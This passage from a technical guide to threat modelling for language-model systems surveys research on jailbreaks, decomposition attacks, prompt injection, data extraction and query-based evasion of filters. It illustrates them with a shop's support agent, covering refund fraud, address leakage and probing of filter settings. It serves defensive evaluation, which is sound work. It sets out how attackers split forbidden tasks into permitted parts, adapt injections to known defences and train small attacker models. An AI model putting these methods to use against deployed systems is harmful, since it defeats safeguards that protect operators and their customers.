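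Jailbreaks reduce the performance of stronger models less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its benchmark performance on average, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 percent when it could think for as long as possible. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable. These were multiple-choice tests, however. In a preliminary trial on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost about 40 percent of its performance under a selection of the jailbreaks.

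A reusable input is worth more to an attacker than a single answer, and companies' rewards reflect this. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get answers to all ten test questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. A team that needed several prompts could win only $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but cut the questions to five, and OpenAI later raised the reward to $50,000.

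The threshold for "reusable" strongly affects how many attacks are counted. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions that score at least half as high on a checklist as an unguarded model's answers. By this rule, testers found 13 high-risk attacks on an older version of Anthropic's filters. Only four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, so requiring all eight would have cut the count by more than two thirds.

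Tool actions are easier to check because they leave traces. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, code repositories and messaging systems. Each task has a list of yes-or-no checks, and the attack fully succeeds only if all of them pass. About three quarters of the checks use fixed rules, such as whether a particular row now exists in a database. The rest rely partly on a language model, for questions such as whether a forged document is plausible.

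Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the tasks to a small Llama model without its safety training. It refused none of the 253 tasks but completed none of them, so an analyst who counted every non-refusal as a success would have reported a success rate of 100 percent instead of zero. Similarly, the shop's agent might write that it has issued a refund without calling the refund tool, or issue the refund without mentioning it in the reply.

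### Recovering training data and behaviour

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) sets out several degrees of success for an attacker trying to copy a model. The strictest requires the copy to give the same output as the original for every possible input. Fidelity requires agreement only on inputs from a chosen distribution. Task accuracy requires the copy to give correct answers, whether or not the original does.

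An attacker who wants training data can vary the prompt and also query several versions of a model that learned from the same text. More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2024), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, wrote an end condition for this attacker. Let x be a passage from the training data and p the text that came before it. Let F₁, …, Fᵣ be ways of modifying a prompt and G₁, …, Gₖ the available versions of the model. The attacker has extracted x if

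Gᵢ(Fⱼ(p)) = x for at least one pair i, j.

More and colleagues tested this on 100,000 passages from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. In the basic set-up, they gave a model 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it continued with the next 50 exactly. They then varied the prompt length, model size and stage of training. Longer prompts and larger models generally recovered more, but shorter prompts and smaller models recovered some passages that the others missed. Combining the attacks about doubled the extraction risk.

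Attackers also recovered more personal data when they had access to several training stages. In a test with 2,000 items, they recovered 33 percent, compared with 22 percent for the best single set-up. Removing duplicate texts from the training data reduced extraction, but a combined attack on models trained on the deduplicated data still recovered as much as the best single attack on models trained on the original data.

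These figures probably overstate what an outsider would gain. More and colleagues had the original text and could recognise a correct result, whereas a real attacker who gets ten different phone numbers in ten replies still has to find out which one is right. More and colleagues acknowledge that this checking takes effort. An analyst could account for it by counting an attack as successful only if the attacker picks out the correct item, which is stricter than requiring the item to appear once.

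### Attackers who need only permitted answers

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary needs the target to produce a forbidden output, so a judge can decide success from the output alone. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are usually attacks of this kind. An inferential adversary wants to learn something forbidden and can succeed even if every reply is permitted, so success depends on what the attacker knows afterwards.

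Inferential adversaries can use a decomposition attack, splitting a forbidden question or task into parts that the target allows and then combining the results. In the version that Glukhov and colleagues tested, a small language model writes several subquestions, sends each to a stronger model in a separate conversation, and extracts the useful part of each reply. It can then write more subquestions based on these answers before answering the original question.

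To measure the attacker's gain, Glukhov and colleagues compare how probable the attacker considers the correct answer before and after the attack. They call the result impermissible information leakage:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before).

Suppose an attacker wants the home address of one of the shop's customers and has narrowed it down to ten equally likely addresses, so p_before is 0.1. The agent never reveals the address, but its answers to harmless-looking questions about the delivery raise the attacker's confidence in the right address to 0.9. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98.

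An attacker who starts with a thousand candidates and raises the probability of the correct address from 0.001 to 0.009 has also become nine times as confident, but still has almost no idea where the customer lives. Because the formula multiplies by the final probability, the leakage is only about 0.02. The formula also ignores growing confidence in a wrong address, which does not help the attacker.

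The measure depends on the attacker's starting point. If an attacker already considers the right address 80 percent likely and ends at 90 percent, the leakage is only 0.11, although they end up as dangerous as the attacker who started at 10 percent. The low figure is reasonable if the shop wants to know what its agent contributed. A leakage figure is therefore meaningless without a statement of what the attacker knew at the start. A tester can read these probabilities directly from a language model but would have to estimate them for a human attacker.

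Glukhov and colleagues collected 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that a filter had flagged as dangerous. They tested decomposition, which splits a question into subquestions, only where the attacking model was not already almost certain of its answer. The attacker could send at most six queries and received no reply when it triggered a filter. Decomposition extracted more information than PAIR, a jailbreak method in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt, and triggered the filters less often. It failed on some simple facts, which have no useful parts to ask about, and it also failed when the attacking model left necessary context out of its subquestions.

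Even if no single reply can leak more than ε, k replies together may leak more than kε. A house number, for example, reveals little without the street, but the two together identify an address. Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound on the total leakage that adds a term to kε for the way replies depend on one another.

The attacker might also have succeeded without the target. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines misuse uplift as the success rate of an attack on a strong, guarded model minus the success rate of a weak, unguarded model that the attacker could use anyway. On 50 difficult biology questions, GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. Two versions of a decomposition attack reached 45 and 51 percent. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing would beat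 1.3 percent, and the weak model, which scored at about chance, is the fairer baseline. Measured against it, the uplift is still substantial, but smaller than the rise from 1.3 percent.

Kothamasu and colleagues found a similar pattern for actions. They gave seven agents each harmful task first whole and then in parts, clearing the conversation after each part. Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed at most 2.8 percent of the whole tasks but between 42.7 and 68.3 percent of the divided ones. Three safety models had judged about 97 percent of the parts harmless. An analyst who scored each request separately would have found almost nothing wrong, because the harm came from combining the parts. The end condition therefore has to cover the whole campaign, even though a defender may find it hard to connect parts that arrive from different accounts.

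The shop's 100-euro limit has the same weakness. A test will confirm that the payment system rejects a refund of 300 euros, but an attacker who places three orders of 100 euros each can collect the same amount in refunds without exceeding the limit.

### Attempts made only to learn about the target

Many attempts in a campaign are meant only to gather information for later ones. Glukhov and colleagues note that someone who searches for adversarial examples by querying an image classifier behaves like an inferential adversary. Most of the queries cause no error, but they reveal which direction to try next. At the shop, an attacker might send an otherwise harmless mail with one suspicious phrase to see whether the automatic note comes back.

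These intermediate goals need their own end conditions, and a natural one is correct prediction. For instance, the attacker has learned enough about the filter if they can predict its verdict on 18 of 20 new mails. The choice of mails matters. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* observes that an attacker who copies a model to prepare adversarial examples cares about altered inputs, and may care most about the original's mistakes. A copy of the shop's filter that agrees with it on ordinary customer mail could therefore be useless to an attacker who needs to know about borderline cases.

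A probe does no damage by itself, so the analyst should assign it no loss and count it as part of the effort the campaign takes. Scoring every mail against the final goal is misleading. If an attacker sends 39 probes and then one mail that wins a refund, the success rate per mail is 2.5 percent, even though the attacker fully achieved their goal.

### Three goals for the support agent

An end condition does not distinguish a refund of 5 euros from one of 100 euros, so the shop also has to state the loss. Anthropic has published an early draft of a severity framework for jailbreaks, which also goes beyond yes or no. The shop settles on three goals and roughly estimates the losses that it cannot read from its accounts.

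| Goal | End condition | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Undeserved refund | The payment log shows a refund for an order that the policy does not cover, and no clerk approved it | The amount refunded, up to 100 euros per order |
| Another customer's address | The agent's replies raise the attacker's confidence in the right address from 10 percent or less to at least 90 percent | 5,000 euros per customer for compensation and legal work |
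| Blocked service | In one week, more than a tenth of the genuine customers whose tickets go to the clerk wait over two working days | 10 euros per late ticket in lost business, plus overtime |

The shop can check the refund condition reliably only in tests, where staff create the orders and know which claims are false. In live mail, a customer who reports a broken vase may be honest. The condition also covers ordinary liars, who would sometimes fool a human clerk too. To measure the risk the agent adds, the shop can give the same false claims to a clerk and subtract the clerk's error rate from the agent's, an approach that borrows the idea of uplift. For a campaign, the shop adds up the refunds across all orders and accounts, so three refunds of 100 euros count as a loss of 300 euros.

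To check the address condition, testers need a test customer whose address they know and an attacking program that reports its probabilities. Searching the agent's replies for the address would catch a direct leak but miss an attacker that pieces it together from delivery details.

Blocked service differs from the other two goals because no single mail can achieve it. Suppose the clerk can handle 60 tickets a day and normally receives 20. If an attacker sends 200 suspicious mails a day and the filter diverts them all to the clerk, there will be a backlog of 160 tickets after the first day. If the clerk works through them in order, a genuine customer who writes the next morning will wait more than two working days. A report that counts diverted mails as failed attacks would count all 200 as failures, even though they caused the delay.

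## Stating what the attacker knows and what each reply teaches

A threat model should state the attacker's goals and knowledge, and should separate what the attacker knows before the first attempt from what they can learn by making attempts. The analyst has to justify any assumptions about the starting knowledge. What the attacker learns afterwards depends on the system's replies, which the operator can measure and partly control.

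### Access to the model

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. White-box access gives an attacker the most information, because the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output. At the other two levels, both black-box, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which include the model's scores at one level and are text alone at the other.

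Scores help attackers because they show which failed attempts came closer to succeeding. Suppose the shop's filter gives one mail a suspicion score of 0.97 and a reworded version 0.91, and diverts both. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the rewording helped, but one who sees only two automatic notes cannot tell which mail came closer to passing. NIST calls attacks that use scores "score-based" and those that use only the final label "decision-based". Having only black-box access is not a great obstacle to attacking ordinary classifiers, since NIST reports that recent techniques typically evade them with fewer than 1,000 queries.

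An attacker may also know a model's architecture but not its parameters, or its parameters but not its training data. If a target has several parts, the threat model needs an entry for each. For example, if the shop runs its agent on an open-weight model, an outsider can download the weights and so has white-box access to the model, but sees only the verdicts of the filter in front of it.

Published success rates often come from tests that give the attacker more access than an outsider has. When Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters that detect prompt injections, they gave the attacking program each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of the filters and 71 percent against the fourth. The shop's customers never see such a score, so these rates apply to an attacker who knows more than they do. Operators can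 also unintentionally reveal probabilities that their service does not display. Verma and colleagues point out that attackers can recover them through a common API setting that adjusts how likely the model is to choose particular tokens.

### Defences, tasks and tools

Knowledge of the defence needs its own entry in the threat model, because an attacker with text-only access to the model may still have read everything about the filter. *DefenseComposer* (2026) studies agents with several defences in sequence. It tests fixed attacks and attacks built with knowledge of the defences and their order. The fixed attacks allow a fair comparison between defences because each faces the same text, while the others test how well a particular combination withstands an attacker who knows it. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives its attacker a written description of the defence, a summary of which tool calls it blocked,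 and 200 attempts.

An attacker who knows what task the agent is doing for its user can write an injection that looks like part of that task. Someone who emails the shop knows the agent will be answering that email, but a courier who plants text in a delivery note does not know whether the agent will read it while handling a refund, a change of address or a complaint about packaging.

The analyst should usually assume that the attacker can find out which tools the model can call. Verma and colleagues describe an attack on a fictional food-delivery service whose model could call functions to fetch the menu, place an order and check whether a customer was eligible for a refund. The attackers used simple prompts that asked for the complete list of functions. Even without the list, anyone who has received a refund from the service's agent knows that it can issue refunds.

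An attacker can also start with knowledge from earlier attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that a ready-made database of attack strategies helped a weaker attacking model more than a stronger one. An analyst who assumes an unskilled attacker should therefore also consider which attack strategies that attacker could download.

### Whether to assume that the design is known

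Kerckhoffs' principle, which Carlini and colleagues applied to machine learning, dates from 1883. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that year that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The key may stay secret because, unlike the design, it is easy to replace. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) puts the principle first in its list of general security norms. It also cites a 2005 essay by the security engineer Ross Anderson, "Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)". As its title suggests, the case for openness depends on how the real world differs from the ideal one.

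Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model one such difference. In their game, hackers choose which system to search for flaws. Good hackers report the flaws they find, and bad hackers exploit them. Only closed systems have a cost to examine. Bad hackers tend to gain more from a flaw, so they are more willing to accept this cost, and closed systems attract a larger share of them. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its flaw first found by someone who will exploit it.

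The proof requires that some good hackers can examine open systems for free. If every hacker has to pay even a little, the proof no longer applies, though Park and Park believe open systems would still be safer in practice. The model suits the company that sells the shop's mail filter, because its many customers give outside researchers a reason to look for flaws. Hardly anyone would examine one shop's refund instructions as a public service, so publishing them would bring little scrutiny and give attackers a guide.

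But the shop can keep its instructions private and still test them against someone who has read them. It is prudent to assume an attacker has read them, because staff leave, vendors publish documentation and the agent may quote them. Nasr and colleagues likewise recommend that companies tell human testers about every defence in the system.

Nasr and colleagues also measured how much secrecy helped one defence. MELON runs an agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as the result of injected text. The attacker is not supposed to know about the second run. With the model Llama-3.3-70B, an automated search still succeeded in 76 percent of cases when given no information about MELON, and in 95 percent when given its paper and code.

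Secrecy thus raised the defence's success rate from 5 percent to 24 percent, a real benefit but not enough to rely on. Both figures come from a search that could make many attempts. Secrecy might matter more against an attacker who can make only one and so cannot find a weakness by trial and error.

Knowing the defence does not always help the attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against rules outside the model. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2 percent of the time, and an attack written specifically against Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. This may show that rules outside the model are harder to evade, but the paper acknowledges that its single handwritten attack may have been weak. Progent also reduced the agent's success at its real work, from 56.3 to 28.5 percent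 on one set of office tasks.

Seeing a system's replies may sometimes help an attacker more than knowing its design. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested a defence for AI systems that answer medical questions. Attacks that exploited knowledge of the defence succeeded in 3 to 14 percent of cases, while an attacker who could rewrite a text up to five times after seeing the answers succeeded in 27 to 35 percent. The rewriting attacks were also stronger without the defence, so these rates are not directly comparable. Relative to the undefended rates, the defence stopped at least 71 percent of the successes that relied on knowledge, but at most 60 percent of those that relied on rewriting.

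### A threat model field by field

AutoPI is a program that tests agents by writing prompt injections and reworking the ones that fail. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) state in unusual detail what their attacker knows.

| Field | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Model internals | No weights, gradients, scores or internal states |
| Operator's instructions | No access |
| Defences | No information about which are in place |
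| User's task | Full knowledge in each scenario |
| Attacker's goal | A specific action that the benchmark sets |
| Where injected text can go | The places that the benchmark provides |
| Feedback on success | A yes or no from the benchmark's own checking program |
| Other feedback | The user's request, the agent's tool calls, the tools' outputs and the visible replies, but no hidden reasoning |

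The label "black-box" understates what this attacker knows, because the attacker sees every tool call and its result. Damianakis and Psounis call the threat model deliberately permissive. They note that a real attacker rarely knows the deployment this well and risks discovery with every failed attempt, and they warn that their success rates do not estimate the risk in real deployments. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, AutoPI succeeded in more than 70 percent of scenarios against the model Qwen3.6-35B, while the benchmark's own fixed injection succeeded in 10.4 percent. Knowing the task, seeing the transcript and trying hundreds of varied texts together produced the increase.

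Damianakis and Psounis added no defence around the models they attacked, so the attacker's lack of knowledge about defences had little effect on these results. AutoPI's success rate might fall considerably against an agent with an unfamiliar filter, and the table's row on defences shows that this question remains open.

Two of the rows would be different for the shop. An outsider who writes to its agent sees the replies but not the tool calls or their outputs. The attacker also has no program that checks whether an attack worked, so they have to wait for the money to arrive to find out.

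### Learning by asking

Early research on attacks against spam filters assumed that the attacker knew the filter perfectly. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) instead asked how many queries an attacker would need. Its attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows, and can submit any other message to see whether it is blocked. A cost function a(x) measures how much worse message x is for the attacker than the ideal one. For a spammer, this might be the number of words that differ from the best sales pitch.

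Write c(x) = 1 if the filter blocks x and c(x) = 0 if it allows it. The best the attacker can hope for is the cheapest message that gets through:

MAC(c, a) = minimum of a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0.

MAC stands for minimal adversarial cost, and ACRE for adversarial classifier reverse engineering. Lowd and Meek call a family of filters "ACRE learnable" under a family of cost functions if one algorithm can always find a message with the minimal cost using a polynomial number of queries. The number of queries is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which includes the number of features, the size of the filter's description and the size of the two starting messages. If the algorithm only guarantees a message within a factor k of the minimal cost, the family is ACRE k-learnable.

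A linear filter adds up a weight for each feature of a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. When features are either present or absent, as words are, working out which ones matter can be computationally intractable. Yet if all changes count equally, an attacker can efficiently find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker can therefore beat the filter without fully understanding it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended this result to a broader class of filters, for which learning the whole boundary between allowed and blocked messages can take exponentially many queries, but finding a good way past it does not.

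Lowd and Meek tested their method on filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of the runs, it found a message within 17 percent of the minimal cost. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list, and the longest run took nearly 6.5 million. These figures exclude the 16 to 28 percent of runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the verdict. A filter's operator would notice 9,000 messages, but Lowd and Meek had designed the method for easy analysis and expected an attacker who knew the field to need far fewer. They also assumed that the filter never changes and always gives the same verdict on the same message, and asked whether what an attacker learns today would still be useful after retraining.

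*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of one scale, with each query moving the attacker towards full knowledge. The attacker knows the task and the training method but not the training data, which acts like a cryptographic key. Suppose no single attack prepared in advance would work against more than a fraction q of the classifiers that training could have produced. The paper proves that the attacker then needs at least about log₂(1/q) yes-or-no queries to succeed reliably. If q is one in a million, that is about 20 queries.

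### How much one reply can teach

The same figure of 20 follows from counting information. One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely candidates. If the attacker expects an attempt to get through with probability p, an allowed-or-blocked reply carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A reply that shows only whether the filter blocked an attempt gives the attacker, on average, at most 1 bit of information when both outcomes are equally likely and about 0.08 bits when the filter blocks 99 percent of attempts. An attacker looking for one hidden fact among 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely candidates needs 20 bits to identify it. That takes at least 20 queries at 1 bit per reply, and at least about 250 on average at 0.08 bits.

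An allowed message gives the attacker far more information than the average reply. It rules out 99 percent of the remaining candidates, while a block rules out only 1 percent. Three allowed messages are enough to reduce a million candidates to about one, so a lucky attacker may need far fewer than 250 attempts.

These minimums depend on several assumptions:

- The candidates are equally likely. An attacker who can guess which are more plausible needs less information.
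- The attacker has to find the exact candidate. If any of a thousand would do, the first figure falls to about 10 and the second to about 125.
- The verdict is the only clue. The wording or timing of a reply could add more.
- The hidden fact stays the same throughout the campaign.
- For the figure of 250, the filter goes on blocking 99 percent of attempts, however much the attacker has learned.

Even when all of these hold, the attacker may need many more queries, because there may be no question that divides the candidates efficiently. An attacker guessing the four-digit return number from the earlier example can test only one number at a time, so they need about 5,000 guesses on average, even though the number contains only 13.3 bits. If the agent reveals the number on request, the attacker gets all 13.3 bits from one reply.

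Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply this reasoning to language models. Let K be the number of equally likely candidates, ε the error rate that the attacker will accept, and I the most information that one reply can give about the hidden fact. The number of queries N then satisfies

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I.

For a million candidates, an accepted error rate of 10 percent and 0.08 bits per reply, this gives about 210 queries. Kaneko and Baldwin also offer a simpler bound, N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I, but it cannot be right in general, so analysts should use the version with K. If one reply reveals a yes-or-no fact with certainty, I is 1 bit and a single query is enough, yet the simpler bound gives a minimum of ten queries for an error rate of one in a thousand.

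Their measurements do not depend on the faulty formula. They attacked seven models, all now old, to obtain harmful answers, hidden instructions or text that the models were supposed to have forgotten. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw scores, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning. Attackers who did not adapt needed far more queries, and seeing the scores made no difference because they ignored the scores.

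The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in 2026, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, that an attacker can get past strong deployed classifiers even when the system hides everything except whether each query was allowed or blocked.

The arithmetic also gives an estimate of how long secrecy delays an attacker. Suppose an attacker needs at least 250 mails to learn a secret filter setting and can send 50 a day without attracting attention. The secret then lasts at least five days on average. That delay is useful if the shop can change the setting twice a week, but of little use if a change takes three months.

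### Practising on a substitute

An attacker can also practise offline on a substitute model, as Biggio and colleagues' attacker did. NIST notes that some attackers query the target to train the substitute, while others combine several existing models and never query the target. How well the attacks then work on the target depends partly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is.

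A substitute for a language-model agent can be very close to the original. An attacker could rent the same commercial model, buy the same mail filter and write refund instructions based on the shop's published policy. Practice on this substitute would not appear in the shop's log. If it narrowed a million possibilities to a thousand, the minimum number of live mails would halve, from 20 to 10 or from about 250 to about 125.

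Practice can also distort comparisons between attackers. Two of the programs that Damianakis and Psounis compared with AutoPI had trained before the test. One of them, PIMiner, had built its library of strategies by attacking Qwen3.6-35B, the model it later faced. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences against models other than the one they came from, the sequences worked far less often. A threat model should therefore specify what the attacker practised on, and count that practice as starting knowledge rather than as live queries.

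### The support agent's knowledge table

The shop assumes that the attacker knows the general design of its system but not the settings or records that it can keep private.

| Fact | Known at the start? | What replies can add |
|---|---|---|
| Refund policy and the attacker's own orders | Yes | Nothing |
| Model behind the agent | Yes, since there are few likely suppliers | Confirmation from the style of the replies |
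| Operating instructions | Their general content | Exact phrases, when the agent explains a refusal |
| Tools | Refunds and order look-ups | The clerk's role, when the agent passes on a ticket |
| 100-euro refund limit | No | The exact amount, from an error message |
| Filter's design | Yes, from the vendor's documentation | Nothing |
| Filter's settings | No | One verdict per mail |
| Other customers' order numbers | No | Whether a number exists, from an error message |
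| How the shop links accounts | No | Very little, unless it blocks one |

The agent repeats error messages from its tools to the customer. When a refund is too large, the payment system's error message includes the limit. The order system returns "no such order" for an invented number but "order belongs to another account" for a real one. An attacker who wants another customer's address can therefore find valid order numbers before asking about any delivery. The shop could use one message for both order errors, but this would confuse customers who mistype a number or write from a different email address.

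The attacker also learns from seeing which mails trigger the automatic note. Suppose 90 percent of an attacker's mails trigger the note, 9 percent get an ordinary refusal from the agent and 1 percent win a refund. An attacker who could see only whether a refund arrived would get at most 0.08 bits per mail. Being able to tell the note from a refusal raises this to about 0.52 bits, which cuts the minimum number of mails needed to identify one of a million candidates from about 250 to about 40. The shop could send the same text in both cases, or even misleading text, but honest customers would receive it too.

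## Setting the attacker's resources: queries, accounts, time and skill

An attacker's resources determine whether they can send the 40 or 250 mails it takes to find a hidden filter setting. The threat model needs to give each resource a figure and a unit, because one analyst might take "strong" or "well resourced" to mean 5 attempts and another 5,000, and both could say they had followed the model.

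| Resource | Unit | Where a figure can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Inputs that reach the target, per goal | The tightest of the other limits |
| Money | Euros per attempt, plus fixed costs | Prices of model access, including stolen or resold access |
| Accounts | Number in use at once, and the price of a replacement | What the operator asks for at registration |
| Time | Days until the attack loses its value | How often the operator changes the model or filter |
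| Computing power | Hours on a given chip, or arithmetic operations | What the attacker could practise on offline |
| Skill | Benchmark score of the attacking model, or hours of expert work | Models that anyone can rent or download |

A profile lists the queries, accounts, time and skill available to one kind of attacker. Two or three profiles are more useful than a single strong attacker, because a defence may stop one kind and not another. If a shop charged a small deposit for each account, the deposit would deter an opportunistic customer but have little effect on a fraud group. An analyst who modelled only the fraud group would conclude that the deposit was useless.

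### From resources to a number of attempts

The analyst first has to define an attempt, which could be one email, one conversation or one run of a search program. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate a web browser, is a good example of how to state the attacker's limits. Its automated attacker gets up to five queries for each pairing of a task with a basic injected text, and stops at the first success. The attacker learns only whether the agent followed the injected instruction, and works within a stated dollar budget. The resulting success rates therefore apply to an attacker who gives up after five tries, not to one who makes 250, as in the tests by He and colleagues.

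The query budget is the smallest of several limits. Let M be the attacker's money, F the fixed costs, c the cost of one attempt, A the number of accounts, r the attempts that each account can make per day without standing out, and T the number of days. Then the number of attempts is at most

N = min( (M − F) / c , A × r × T ).

An attacker with 100 euros, fixed costs of 20 euros and a cost of 5 cents per attempt can pay for 1,600 attempts. But with ten accounts, each limited to three mails a day, the attacker can send only 420 mails in two weeks. More money would help only if it bought more accounts or more time.

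The list price of a commercial model is a high estimate for c, because some attackers use stolen or resold access. The price of replacing an account often matters more than the number of accounts an attacker starts with, since operators ban accounts and attackers open new ones.

Time limits an attacker in two ways. The campaign loses its value at some point, for example when the shop replaces its filter. An attacker who bases each attempt on the last reply also has to wait for that reply. If the shop takes ten minutes to answer, one chain of attempts can have at most 144 steps a day, however many accounts the attacker controls. Extra accounts let the attacker run more chains in parallel, but this helps much less when each step depends on the one before. Delaying replies therefore slows an attacker who learns from them more than one who works through a fixed list of attempts.

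### The gap between attacker and target

The skill of an attacking model is harder to quantify. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) scored both attackers and targets on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful requests, using four published methods in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse to take part.

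More capable models were better attackers and also more resistant targets. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two scores, but only after a change of scale. The logit, or log-odds, of a proportion p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 when p is 50 percent, and it grows without limit as p approaches 100 percent. If a is the attacker's benchmark score and t the target's, both written as fractions, the gap is

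δ = logit(a) − logit(t),

and the median line across targets is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 δ − 0.79.

Suppose the attacker scores 60 percent and the target 80 percent. Their logits are 0.41 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.98. The line gives 1.73 × (−0.98) − 0.79 = −2.49, which converts to a success rate of about 8 percent. Entering the gap as a plain difference of −0.20 would give 24 percent, about three times the correct rate.

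| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap in log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 75% | 80% | −0.29 | 22% |
| 75% | 95% | −1.85 | 2% |

The attacker is 20 points behind in two of these rows, but the predictions differ, at 8 and 2 percent, because a few points near the top of the scale represent a large difference in log-odds.

The success rate here is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of up to 25 attempts worked, using the best of the four methods. It is close to an ASR@25, not the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The requests went to chat models, so the shop cannot use the line to predict how often prompt injections would succeed against an agent with tools.

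The line fits most of the 29 targets well. A curve fitted to Qwen2.5 models closely predicted the results for closed models from OpenAI and Google that were more capable than any of the attackers. Panfilov and colleagues left four early Llama models out of the median line because they resisted attacks far better than their scores would suggest. Their resistance suggests that heavy safety training can protect a model against attackers much more capable than it is.

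A benchmark score is only a proxy for skill at attacking. Attack success correlated more strongly with the social-science parts of the benchmark than with science and engineering, possibly because attacking and social science both draw on an understanding of how people think and react. The ability to recognise a promising attempt mattered only when attempts were scarce. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and changed the model that scored its attempts. A better scorer barely changed the success rate over 25 attempts, but it raised the success rate of the attempt it ranked highest. A courier who can plant text in only one delivery note therefore needs this ability more than someone who can keep writing to the shop.

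Panfilov and colleagues used the line to forecast that any attacker of fixed ability will become less effective as models improve. They assigned a human tester a score of 89.8 percent. Based on the median line, the tester would succeed on 31 percent of requests against a target with the same score, and on 11 percent against a target that scores 95 percent.

### Training an attacker for the job

The forecast assumes that general ability determines skill at attacking, and Panfilov and colleagues warned that specially trained attackers might break that assumption. Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained such an attacker, Slingshot. It has no tools and can only talk to an agent that has them, such as one with access to bank records. An attack succeeds if the agent makes a forbidden tool call or reveals a secret, and a program can check for both.

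Slingshot started as an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, and its target was a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, Qwen2.5. Nellessen and Kachman trained Slingshot by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and gave it the main reward when an attack worked. They gave it no examples of successful attacks. They tested it with 100 attempts on each of 41 new tasks.

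| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded, averaged over tasks | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| Tasks solved within ten attempts | 15.0% | 80.4% |
| Average attempts to first success, solved tasks only | 52.3 | 1.3 |

The drop from 52.3 to 1.3 attempts covers only tasks that the attacker solved. After training, it still failed to solve about a fifth of the tasks within ten attempts. Nellessen and Kachman selected tasks on which the untrained model nearly always failed, so the improvement would probably be smaller on a more ordinary set.

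The training took 156 hours on an A100, a common data-centre chip, which would cost 312 euros at an assumed rent of 2 euros an hour. It saves about 51 live attempts per solved task, so if each attempt costs 5 cents, the training pays for itself after roughly 120 tasks. An attacker short of accounts rather than money could benefit as early as the first task, because the practice takes place on the attacker's own copy of a target. An analyst should therefore set computing power and live attempts together, since an attacker can use more of one to need less of the other.

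Slingshot shows that a small model can learn to beat a larger one, which the capability gap alone would not predict. But the trained attacker's skill did not transfer reliably to other models. Without further training, it succeeded in 57.8 percent of attempts against DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0 percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in at most 1 percent against Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 3. The Gemini result is also less impressive than it looks, because the untrained attacker had reached 40.7 percent with a plain prompt that contained no advice on strategy. Panfilov and colleagues had noted that attackers trained on one target often do poorly against newer ones. Training therefore seems to make an attacker much stronger against a particular kind of target without making it more skilled in general.

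### Hours of expert work

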